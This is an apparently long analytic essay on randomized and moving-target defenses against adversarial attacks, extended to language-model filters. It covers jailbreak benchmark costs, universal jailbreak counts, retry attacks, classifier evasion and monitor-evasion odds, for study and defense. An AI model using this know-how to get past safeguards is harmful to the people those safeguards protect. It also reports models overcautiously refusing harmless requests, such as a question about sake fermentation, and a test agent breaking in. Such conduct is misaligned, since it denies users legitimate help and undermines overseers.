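Pinot and colleagues let the defender randomize but not the attacker. This restriction doesn't weaken the attacker as long as the defender commits first. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, showed that against any given mixture, the attacker has a best response that changes each input deterministically. The attacker needs to randomize only if he must commit before seeing the classifier.

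Meunier and colleagues let both players randomize and returned to an attacker who can make any change up to a fixed size without penalty. They proved that, under mild conditions on how the players measure errors, the lowest risk the defender can secure by committing first equals the highest risk the attacker can secure by committing first. This extends von Neumann's minimax theorem to a game with infinitely many classifiers and attacks. It follows that approximate mixed equilibria always exist, meaning that for any positive margin, there is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than that margin by deviating. If the defender chooses from a finite list of classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists.

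In one example, half of the data is negative and sits at 0 on a line. The other half is positive, divided equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels everything below −1/2 positive, and the other labels everything above 1/2 positive. Used alone, each has a risk of 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss lowers the risk to 3/4, because the attacker has to move each negative point either left or right and guesses wrong half the time. If he always moved them right, the defender could switch to the first classifier and cut the risk to 1/2. If he also chooses the direction with a fair coin toss, neither player can do better by changing strategy.

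The mixture is the best the defender can do with those two classifiers, but she would do better by simply labeling everything negative. This rule is correct on half of the data whatever the attacker does, so its risk is 1/2.

The existence of a mixed equilibrium doesn't show that randomizing is necessary, because a pure equilibrium counts as a mixed one with all the probability on one strategy. According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog proved that, with two labels, the game has an approximate pure equilibrium if the defender may use any classifier.

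### A fixed rule that does as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues settled the case of two labels with a simple construction. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a randomized classifier calls the input *x* positive. Choose a threshold *t* between 0 and 1, and let the fixed classifier *h*ₜ call *x* positive whenever *p*(*x*) is greater than *t*. They proved that

*R*(*p*) ≥ average over *t* of *R*(*h*ₜ) ≥ lowest *R*(*h*ₜ).

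So for every randomized classifier with two labels, some fixed classifier does at least as well. For a mixture of finitely many classifiers, the first "≥" is an equality.

This is because threshold rules are nested. When an input's true label is negative, the attacker's best change is the one that raises *p*(*x*) the most, since it fools every threshold rule that any other change could fool. The threshold rules therefore have no matching penny gap, and the risk of drawing one at random is the average of their risks. At least one of the rules has a risk no higher than that average.

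In the example with straight lines, the mixture gives two threshold rules. The first labels a point positive if either line does. The attacker can fool it at all three negative points, so its risk is 1/2. The second labels a point positive only if both lines do. The attacker can't push a negative point across both lines or the positive point across either, so its risk is 0. The average of the two risks is 1/4, which is the risk of the mixture. The defender can therefore eliminate the attacker's remaining successes by using the second rule instead of tossing a coin between the lines.

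This is compatible with the earlier finding that no line has a risk below 1/3, because the combined rule uses two lines, and its positive region is the wedge where their half-planes overlap. The fixed classifier in the theorem comes from a larger set that includes both the defender's original classifiers and combinations of them. For a mixture of several classifiers, these combinations are weighted votes with various thresholds. If, for any two classifiers in the original set, the set also contains the classifiers whose positive regions are the union and the overlap of theirs, randomizing among its members can't help.

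The same reasoning applies to filters for language models, which usually either allow or block a request. Suppose a developer has two filters. An attacker can reword any harmful request to get past either filter, but no wording gets past both. Each filter wrongly blocks 4% of harmless requests, and the two never block the same harmless request.

| Rule | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
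|---|---|---|
| Pick a filter by coin toss | 50% | 4% |
| Block if either filter objects | 0% | 8% |
| Block only if both object | 100% | 0% |

The coin toss is exactly halfway between the two fixed rules, so one of them is at least as good however the developer weighs the two kinds of mistake. The coin toss could still be useful if she had a strict limit of, say, 5% on blocked harmless requests, since it would be the only one of the three rules that stays within the limit and blocks any harmful requests.

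Another reason to randomize is that it takes less computation. A vote runs every classifier on every input, while a mixture runs only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that the best fixed ensembles need four to five times as much computation. The best fixed rule may also be hard to find or train, since the theorem only guarantees that it exists.

### More than two labels

With three or more labels, a randomized classifier can beat every fixed one, no matter how rich the set of classifiers is. Suppose three equally common inputs have different labels, and the attacker can make any two of them look identical but not all three. Then, for each pair, the classifier can be shown an input that could have come from either member.

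A fixed classifier has to give each ambiguous input a single label. To protect one of the three original inputs, it has to assign that input's label to both of its ambiguous cases, which leaves the other two inputs open to attack. Its lowest possible risk is therefore 2/3. A randomized classifier can toss a fair coin to choose between the two possible labels in each ambiguous case. It is then right half the time on each of the three inputs, so its risk is 1/2.

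Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, turned this into a general method for data with finitely many points. They draw a graph that connects two data points if they have different labels and the attacker can make them look identical. A fixed classifier can fully protect only a set of points with no connections between them, so the best one protects the set with the most data. A randomized classifier can partially protect each point, as long as the protection of all the points that share an ambiguous input adds up to at most 1.

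| Arrangement of equally common points, all with different labels | Best fixed risk | Best randomized risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three points, every pair in conflict, no input common to all three | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Three points that can all become the same input | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ring of five, each in conflict with its two neighbors | 3/5 | 1/2 |

In the ring of five, a fixed classifier can protect at most two points, because any third would be next to one of them. With only two labels, every ring must have an even number of points, because neighbors in conflict have opposite labels. A fixed classifier can then protect every second point, which gives a risk of 1/2 when the points are equally common, the same as the coin toss.

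Randomizing can help only if the graph has at least one of three features. The first is a ring of four or more points with no shortcuts across it. The second is such a ring with its connections reversed, so that points that were connected are now separate and vice versa. The third is a group of points that all conflict with one another but have no single ambiguous input in common, like the three points above. None of these features guarantees a benefit, and the researchers expect that no quickly checkable condition does. But the benefit can be large, and they constructed data for which the best randomized risk is lower than the best fixed risk by almost 1/2.

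These examples show that the theorem about fixed classifiers can't be extended to three or more labels. They are artificial, though, and don't indicate how often real data has such a structure.

### What happened in experiments

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture. They trained one image classifier with adversarial training, then used ordinary training for a second on images altered to fool the first. The mixture used the first classifier 80% of the time. They tested it with an attack adapted to mixtures, which ran for five times as many steps as the attack used in training. Under this attack, the mixture classified 55% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On unaltered images, it was slightly less accurate, at 80% instead of 83%.

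Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this attack was a poor test of mixtures. It searched for the change that most increased the average loss of the two classifiers. That change can be a compromise that fools neither classifier, even when another change would fool one of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the mixtures and tested them with an attack designed for mixtures. The table gives accuracy under attack.

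| Network and images | Adversarial training alone | Mixture, earlier attack | Mixture, better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-10 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In every reported comparison, across five kinds of network and four sets of images, the mixture was weaker than the single classifier it was supposed to improve. The best weight for the second classifier was zero. More effort with the earlier attack wouldn't have revealed this. With ten random restarts, the mixture of ResNet-20 networks appeared slightly stronger, at 63% instead of 61.1%.

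Their theorem for two classifiers explains the failure. The second classifier had no adversarial training, and an attacker could fool it on every image, for a risk of 100%. The first ResNet-20 had a risk of about 54%. Mixing would therefore have helped only if, on more than 46% of all images, the attacker could fool each classifier but no single change fooled both. That is about five in six of the images on which the attacker could fool the first. Such a high share is unlikely, because a change that fools one network often fools others too.

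Even training networks to have different weaknesses may not be enough. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks that other researchers had trained for this purpose with a method called DVERGE. Each network got about 87% of images right when the attack targeted one of the others. If an attacker could fool only one network at a time, an even mixture of the three would be right about 58% of the time. Under the better attack, which looked for changes that fooled several networks at once, the mixture was right only 15% of the time.

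Later mixtures have produced smaller gains. Meunier and colleagues trained up to four networks together and beat ordinary adversarial training by little more than one percentage point, but four networks took about 12 times as long to train. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag introduced a training method for mixtures that matched the robustness of leading fixed ensembles with a fraction of the computation.

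### What a designer can check

A designer considering a randomized defense should first find out whether its members have different weaknesses. This means searching for inputs that fool as many members as possible, weighted by how often each one runs. The DVERGE result shows why attacking each member separately and checking whether the others resist isn't enough. With two members, the designer only needs to compare the even mixture with the better member alone. If the defense makes a two-way decision and it is practical to run every member, the designer should also compare a fixed rule that combines their answers.

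Like the guard's schedule, the draw must stay hidden until the attacker has acted. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every classifier and its probability and can query the system as often as he likes while preparing, but can't see or influence the draw. If he can predict which classifier will run, even with a fresh draw for each input, the risk rises to the average of the members' risks. In the example with risks of 40% and 50%, the even mixture's risk would rise from 35% to 45%, which is worse than using the better classifier alone.

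Finally, the designer has to consider whether the attacker can try more than once. Every risk in these theorems is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A fixed classifier with a risk of 1/2 protects half of the inputs no matter how often the attacker tries, but a mixture with the same risk may soon fail on all of them if he can resend the same input.

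## What changes when the attacker can try again, and what does each try cost?

An attacker who resends an input to a randomized defense gets a new random draw each time, and he needs only one attempt to succeed. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it.

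### The Nag Factor

If a randomized classifier labels a certain input correctly with probability *p*, independently on each try, it labels that input correctly *N* times in a row with probability *p*ᴺ. A filter that stops a harmful message 90% of the time therefore has a 35% chance of stopping it ten times in a row, and a 10% chance of stopping it 22 times in a row. The attacker can get through by resending the same message, without improving it or understanding the filter.

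A developer can remove the randomness by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so that the defense uses the same draw every time. On one attempt, the fixed version is on average as accurate as the randomized one, because its draw came from the same distribution. Repeated attempts weaken only the randomized version. This holds on average across all inputs, but not for each input. If the fixed draw fails on a particular message, it fails on that message every time.

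How much repeated attempts weaken a defense depends on how its errors are spread across inputs. Two randomized classifiers can both be right 90% of the time on a single attempt but differ widely over ten. A classifier with a 90% chance of being right on every input will get only about 35% of inputs right ten times in a row. One that is always right on 80% of inputs and right half the time on the rest will still get about 80% right all ten times.

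Lucas and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes. The share of images that the classifier always got right fell as the number of attempts rose if each vote used fresh noise, but stayed level if the random seed was fixed. The randomized version did worse at every number of copies per vote, including the 100 used in the original defense. None of the images had been altered to fool the classifier, so the experiment isolates the effect of repetition.

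They also ran optimized attacks against randomized and fixed versions of three defenses. The two versions of smoothing were about equally robust once each vote included about five copies, and the two versions of a defense built on an energy-based model were nearly identical. The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the attacker's changes.

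| Noise that DiffPure adds | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The same every time | 67% |
| Two patterns in alternation | 83% |
| New every time | 88% |

Rotating among three patterns worked as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the noise removal. That is fair, but 21 percentage points is still a large difference. Repeated attempts could erase this difference. If every image had the same 88% chance of being classified correctly on each attempt, accuracy would fall to 77% after two attempts, 68% after three and 60% after four, which is below the fixed version. The decline would probably be slower in practice, because some images are easier to protect than others.

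Fixing the seed has drawbacks. It voids the mathematical guarantee that randomized smoothing can provide, which is that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter the result. An attacker who knows the fixed noise can also tune an image to it, although this made almost no difference in the tests with five or more copies. A fixed seed would do little to protect a language model, because an attacker can change one word of a request and see whether the new version gets through.

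### One attempt or many

This is consistent with the proofs that mixing classifiers can lower the average loss on a single attempt. The Nag Factor concerns the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and a defense can do better on one measure and worse on the other.

The two classifiers have risks of 40% and 50%, and on 20% of inputs the attacker can fool either one but not both with the same change. Their even mixture has a risk of 35% when the attacker gets one attempt. If he can resend his input, a change that fools only one of the classifiers works half the time on each attempt, so he succeeds at least once in two attempts three-quarters of the time, and always succeeds eventually if his attempts are unlimited.

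| Attempts allowed | Better classifier alone | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 2 | 40% | 42.5% to 52.5% |
| Unlimited | 40% | 50% to 70% |

The ranges depend on how many inputs have a single change that fools both classifiers. The mixture loses its advantage on the second attempt because an attacker with enough attempts can exploit the weak spots of both classifiers, so the matching penny gap no longer provides any protection.

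If the attacker could beat each classifier used alone, mixing them can't make the defense worse, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the attacker retries. An even mixture of ten classifiers with separate weak spots lets the attacker through 10% of the time on the first attempt and 65% of the time within ten attempts.

### Random changes to the input

Many defenses for image classifiers rotate, rescale or blur an image at random before classifying it. Researchers long assumed that such a defense forces the attacker to average over many random draws at each step of the attack. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated published attacks on five randomized defenses without the averaging. The attacks still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, and one used 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000.

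A search that takes hundreds of small steps is also a form of repetition. Each step gets a new random draw, so the random effects largely cancel out over the search.

Averaging did help the attacker against heavier noise. But a developer who adds that much randomness has to train the model on randomly altered images, or it will make too many mistakes on ordinary ones. As the model learns to ignore the alterations, they also hinder the attacker less. If the model's output never depended on which alteration was drawn, the attacker could ignore the defense.

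Gao and colleagues proved this trade-off for a simple problem with two classes, then observed it in a defense that combines several random transformations. Training the model on transformed images raised its ordinary accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. They still think randomness can be useful against attackers who can make few queries and know little about the transformations. A developer who wants to rely on randomness therefore needs to limit the number of tries.

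### When a failed try can end the attack

Let *s* be the chance that a try succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failed try ends the attacker's access, for example because the provider bans his account. He succeeds at once with probability *s*. With probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*), he fails but keeps his access, which puts him back where he started. His total chance of success, *P*, therefore satisfies

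*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)*P*,

which gives

*P* = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

| Chance that a failed try ends access | *s* = 0.1% | *s* = 1% | *s* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 53% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Filtering and detection work much better together than either does alone. If there is no risk of a ban, a better filter only delays a patient attacker. Cutting *s* from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of tries he needs from about 100 to about 1,000. If each failed try carries a 10% risk of a ban, the same improvement cuts his total chance of success from 9% to 1%.

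The formula assumes that *s* and *d* stay the same from one try to the next. An attacker who learns from refusals will raise *s*, and a provider that looks for patterns across an account's requests may raise *d*.

The provider also can't make *d* as high as it likes, because detectors flag some harmless requests too. If one harmless request in 10,000 leads to a ban, a customer who makes 1,000 harmless requests has nearly a 10% chance of being banned.

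### New accounts

A banned attacker may open another account. Each account gives him the same chance *P*, so he needs 1/*P* accounts on average. With *s* at 1%, that is about 11 accounts if *d* is 10% and about 50 if *d* is 50%. If he can keep buying accounts, his total chance of success returns to 100%, and bans affect only what he pays.

Write *c* for the cost of a try, *A* for the cost of an account and *V* for the value of a success to the attacker. He needs 1/*s* tries on average, plus one account to start with and another after each ban. His expected cost is

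*c*/*s* + *A* × (1 + (1 − *s*)*d*/*s*).

The attack is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than this expected cost. Each new account puts the attacker back in the same position, so an attack that wasn't worth starting isn't worth continuing unless he has learned something from his failures. The table gives the expected cost when *s* is 1% and each try costs 10 cents.

| Cost of an account | No bans | *d* = 10% | *d* = 50% |
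|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | $30 | $228 | $1,020 |
| $500 | $510 | $5,460 | $25,260 |

Bans are useless when accounts are free. Any legal risk that comes with a ban makes each ban worse for the attacker, as a higher account price would, much as the penalty for a failed attack helped protect the airport.

In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, suggested requiring customers to deposit $500 before using the latest models. An attacker whose account was closed would lose whatever he hadn't spent. An honest customer would lose little, since the deposit pays for ordinary use, and wouldn't have to show identification. Gleave considers account bans weak for now because people can buy accounts from resellers. Anthropic doesn't let people in China open accounts, but everyone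 Gleave knows there has one.

### How many tries do attacks on language models need?

Most language models are randomized, whether or not as a deliberate defense, because they draw each word from a probability distribution. Simply repeating a harmful request still achieves little against the leading models. For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent 360 harmful requests to each of four models, ten times per request, without any jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 never complied, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied with one request, and Grok 4.5 complied with 15.

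Varying the request works far better, at least on weaker models. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave different attacks the same number of tries against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. An attack that randomly changes the wording succeeded on 43.5% of harmful requests within five tries and 96% within 100. Another, in which a second language model revises the failed attempts, did better within five tries (60.5%) but worse within 100 (91.5%).

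If all requests had been equally hard, a 43.5% success rate within five tries would mean a chance of about 11% per try, and attacks would have succeeded on practically every request within 100 tries. They failed on 4%, which suggests that some requests are much better protected than others, just as the classifier was always right on most inputs but not on all.

He and colleagues count queries to the target model partly because each one exposes the attacker to rate limits, abuse detection and suspension. *TRACE* (2026) instead converts effort into a cost per success, dividing the average amount spent per request by the success rate. If an attacker spends $2 per request and succeeds on 10% of them, each success costs $20. *TRACE* then compares this figure with the cost for an undefended model.

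A metric can also count an attacker's queries but give them little weight. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives each successful attack a score that falls as the number of queries rises, but with the settings in its experiments, even a success that uses the whole query budget scores at least 0.8 out of 1.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure effort by the number of arithmetic operations an attack requires. They borrow the term "work factor" from computer security, where engineers judge a system by how much work it takes to break. A defender doesn't need perfect protection if she can make attacks take more work than they are worth.

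The computation an attacker needs depends on the most efficient attack available. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested attacks on two small models from the same family, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. To succeed on half the requests, a gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation with the larger model, but an attack using ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much. An attacker choosing a best response would use the templates and so face the smaller increase. Some of that increase may reflect the extra computation that a larger model needs for any answer. The template attack still took only about 23 trillion operations per request, which a modern graphics processor running at full speed can do in about a second.

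They also found that the cost varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm within a single model. A model can therefore look expensive to attack on average even when the help a particular attacker wants is cheap to get.

### The price of a known attack

Timm and colleagues estimated the dollar cost of attacking leading commercial models in July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them.

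The 360 harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 in each area. Each combination started with eight requests per area. Combinations that succeeded on at least half moved on to 24 new requests, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72. Timm and colleagues called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

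| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok in at least one area, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The dollar figures are for random search, so they don't reflect the expert's higher success rate or the cost of the expert's time.

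The two lower figures are averages over all the jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one in a given area, taking into account that many successful combinations are near-duplicates. Their attacker tests each combination on eight requests and checks it on about 100 only if it passes. He would spend $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the area. The quick first test alone saves him most of the money, since without it he would spend $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini.

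Biology was an exception, because nobody found a universal jailbreak in that area for any of the four models. Grok and Gemini got the same estimate there as the two stronger models, more than $14,200. The figure is based on a statistical rule that if 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work. It therefore reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any particular safeguard, since a model just out of reach of these techniques would get the same result as one far beyond them.

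The counts for the weaker models are probably too low, because the automated graders missed 24% of the responses that people judged to be real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2% of the others. But a response could count as a success without being accurate, as long as it was detailed and relevant, so the test doesn't measure how much the answers would help an attacker.

### What known techniques can't show

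A good score here doesn't prove that a model is strong, because the test covers only some attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because searching against the live model for every combination would have taken too many resources.

Developers can also train their models against a published list of techniques. This is useful if real attackers use those techniques, but it makes a good score on the list weaker evidence that the model resists other attacks.

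In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that a good result is "not a certificate of safety." It also says that the dollar figures assume an attacker with its own tools, and measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what one would sell for. An attacker without those tools might have to spend much more, while one who gets a working jailbreak from another attacker would spend almost nothing.

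### How long do experts need?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has used working time as a rough measure of effort. Its researchers look for universal jailbreaks and may use any method, including new ones. Davies (2025) reported these times in a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes (older model) | More than 7 hours (newer model) |
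| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Latest models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The team broke every model it tested. The time needed to break a model rose from 10 minutes to seven hours, which is real progress, but the team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew. The increase therefore partly reflects the difference between using a known attack and finding a new one. The team had also spent two years on this work, so most attackers would need longer.

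Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' deliberate investment, such as in separate classifiers that detect harmful exchanges. In a public competition, models that scored higher on a test of scientific reasoning were only slightly harder to break. The gap between biology and other subjects also fits Davies's explanation, since the same model can be well protected in one area and poorly in another.

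By summer 2026, Gleave was saying that experts needed on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-protected models. At $100 an hour, seven hours of work would cost $700, and three full-time weeks would cost $12,000. Labor may cost more than queries for attackers who have to search for a new jailbreak.

### Is the answer still useful?

A jailbreak may get past the safeguards but make the model less capable, which lowers *V*, the value of a success. Researchers call this loss of capability the jailbreak tax. If it were large, it could deter attackers even when the safeguards failed.

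*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks lowered models' scores on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, set to think as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request in code, and the stronger models were better at decoding it and still had enough capacity to answer well.

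The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that required more reasoning. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%, so the loss may still matter for complicated projects.

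The strongest attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's scores by only about 2%. This automated method searches for text that evades a classifier. On 25 harmful biology requests, it got past Anthropic's classifiers 92% to 100% of the time on the three protected models. The texts that evaded the classifier best did no more damage to the answers than the others. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks to reduce a model's capability when they argue that the model is safe.

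These models were older than those on FAR.AI's leaderboard, so the result doesn't show that the same attack would work on Claude Fable 5.

### Why Gleave now favors the defender

Gleave spent about a decade working on adversarial robustness and mostly argued that attackers had the advantage. In the same interview, he said that the defense now seems to have the advantage "with the right technologies," at least when an attacker wants detailed help with a harmful project over many messages.

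One reason is that the attacker has to get past several layers at once, such as the model's own training, separate monitors and account bans. Another is that his task is longer than fooling an image classifier, which only requires changing a single label. To get help with a weapon, he needs the model to understand what he wants and keep cooperating for thousands of words without triggering a monitor. Gleave finds that even a jailbroken model tends to spell out its harmful plan in its reasoning, where a monitor can read it.

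Repetition works against an attacker who has to get every reply past a monitor. If the monitor had an independent 5% chance of catching him at each reply, he would get through 50 replies undetected only about 8% of the time. But in practice the chances aren't independent. A method that evades the safeguards once will usually do so again, which is why a universal jailbreak is valuable, and layers that rely on the same signals can fail together.

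Gleave thinks a determined expert can still break all current models, and that they aren't ready for attacks by a state or a well-funded criminal group. Davies was more pessimistic in 2025, expecting dedicated attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defenses improved. Their views are compatible if attacks keep requiring more resources but some attackers are willing to spend them.

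Gleave considers requests with both harmful and legitimate uses the hardest cases. A provider can lower *s* by refusing anything close to a dangerous subject, but this can also block harmless requests. Gleave says Claude Fable 5 once treated a question about how sake ferments as a biological risk. Such broad refusals may be tolerable in biology, but in computer security attackers and defenders often need the same help. When OpenAI investigated a break-in by one of its own test agents, it had to use a model with downloadable weights because the closed models refused to assist.

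## When does changing the defense over time help?

If an expert needs days or weeks to find a universal jailbreak, a developer might change the model's defenses before the expert gets much use out of it. Security researchers call this a moving-target defense. The defender changes the configuration over time so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. She can do this in three ways:

- **Switching:** She prepares several configurations, such as different filters, and moves from one to another.
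- **Renewal:** She brings in a new configuration at intervals, whether or not anyone has broken the old one, much as some companies make staff change their passwords every few months.
- **Patching:** She changes the configuration when she learns of an attack that works.

A randomized defense draws again for every request, but its probabilities stay the same, so an attacker's knowledge of them stays accurate. A moving-target defense keeps one configuration for a while. During that time the attacker can probe it like any fixed defense, but an attack he finds may stop working when the configuration changes.

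Switching reuses old configurations, so a patient attacker can save an attack until the configuration it beats is in use again. Once he has an attack for each configuration, he only needs to try them in turn. Renewal avoids this by never reusing a configuration. Patching requires fewer changes, but the defender has to find out that something has failed.

Researchers don't always use the term this way. Several systems that their designers call moving-target defenses make a random draw for every request, so an attacker can retry until an attack succeeds.

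### Choosing among neural networks

Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, describe one such system, which holds several image classifiers and picks one at random for each image. The defender finds the best probabilities by solving a Bayesian Stackelberg game in which a user is an attacker with probability *α* and honest otherwise. An honest user and the defender both get a payoff equal to the chosen network's accuracy on unaltered images. An attacker's payoff is the percentage of images misclassified, and the defender gets the remainder. She therefore maximizes

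*α* × (accuracy under the attacker's best response) + (1 − *α*) × (accuracy on unaltered images).

If every user is honest, the defender always runs the most accurate network. If every user is an attacker, only the first term matters. The table shows that case for three networks that read handwritten digits: a convolutional network (A), a simpler multilayer network (B) and a recurrent network (C). Each attack targets one of the networks, and each figure is the share of images misclassified.

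| Defender runs | Attack built for A | Attack built for B | Attack built for C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 52% | 25% | 88% |
| B | 64% | 98% | 62% | 98% |
| C | 64% | 76% | 90% | 90% |
| Even mixture | 72% | 75% | 59% | 75% |
| Best mixture (27% A, 6% B, 67% C) | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The best mixture makes all three attacks equally effective, just as the guard's best schedule made both targets equally attractive. But it still fails on 71% of images, because an attack built for one defense often works on the others. The attack built for A also fools B and C 64% of the time.

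Sengupta and colleagues measure this problem with what they call differential immunity. Let *e* be the percentage of images on which a given attack fools a given network. For each attack, compute

(highest *e* − lowest *e* + 1) / (highest *e* + 1),

where the highest and lowest are taken over the networks. The differential immunity of the whole set is the smallest of these numbers. It is near 0 if some attack works about equally well on every network, and near 1 if every attack is nearly harmless to at least one. For the attack built for A, the calculation is (88.4 − 63.6 + 1)/(88.4 + 1), or about 0.29, and the other two attacks give higher values. The measure ignores everything between the extremes, so an attack that always fools nine networks and never fools the tenth gets a perfect 1.

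They also tested six networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using attacks that add one fixed pattern to any image. They report a differential immunity of 0.34, although the values in their payoff table give 0.40. Under attack, the best mixture classified 42% of images correctly, compared with 22% for the best single network.

The mixture's weights matter here, as they did for the guard. In a third test, with adversarially trained digit networks, the payoffs imply that an even mixture would misclassify 23% of images, the best single network 20%, and the best mixture 16%. These figures are rough because the strongest attack in that test ran on only 20 images.

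All these results assume that the attacker picks from a short list of known attacks, each built for one network. Dbouk and Shanbhag's later work on mixtures showed how much better an attacker can do by searching for changes that fool several networks at once. The probabilities in *MTDeep* are optimal for its game, but that game doesn't include these stronger attacks.

### How often to change

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, model the timing of changes. Two players compete to control one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any moment by paying a cost, but neither can see who is in control until making a move. A player's payoff is the share of time in control minus the average amount spent on moves. Researchers still build on the game. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), for example, adds insiders to it.

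Van Dijk and colleagues proved that when neither player learns anything during the game, moving at regular intervals from a random starting time beats any schedule that has the same average rate but draws each gap between moves at random. If the defender moves every 8 hours, an attacker who takes over at a random moment keeps control for 4 hours on average. If the gaps are instead 4 or 12 hours with equal probability, the average gap is still 8 hours, but three-quarters of all moments fall in the 12-hour gaps, so the attacker keeps control for 5 hours on average.

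Changing the defense at regular intervals fails if the attacker can find out when the defender last moved. He can take over just after a change and keep control for almost the full 8 hours between changes. The defender does better with exponentially distributed gaps, because the time since the last change then doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. His best response is to move at regular intervals and ignore what he has learned about her timing. In experiments, the defender did better still by waiting a fixed time after each change before starting the random wait.

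Costs matter as much as timing. Suppose a takeover costs the attacker the equivalent of 6 hours of control. If the defender moves every 8 hours on a schedule he can't predict, each takeover gives him 4 hours of control on average, so he does better to give up. If he knows her timing, he gets nearly 8 hours and keeps attacking. She would then have to move at least every 6 hours to drive him out. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that fast changes are a good defense only if they cost the defender much less than an attack costs the attacker.

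### When the attacker has to search first

In FlipIt, a player who moves takes control immediately. An attacker who wants a jailbreak has to find one first, and Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* adds this delay to the game.

Suppose an attacker needs 7 hours to find an attack and must start again whenever the defender changes the system's configuration. If she changes it every 24 hours, he has a working attack for the last 17 of them, so the system is vulnerable 71% of the time. If she changes it every 8 hours, the system is vulnerable 12.5% of the time. If she changes it every 7 hours, he never has a working attack.

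But some attacks will survive the change. Let *s* be the probability that an attack still works afterward, and let *D* be the number of hours between changes, with *D* at least 7. With probability *s*, the attacker starts the new period with a working attack, and otherwise he searches for another 7 hours. The system is therefore vulnerable for this share of the time:

1 − (1 − *s*) × 7/*D*.

| Time between changes | No attacks survive | Half survive | 80% survive |
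|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 71% | 85% | 94% |
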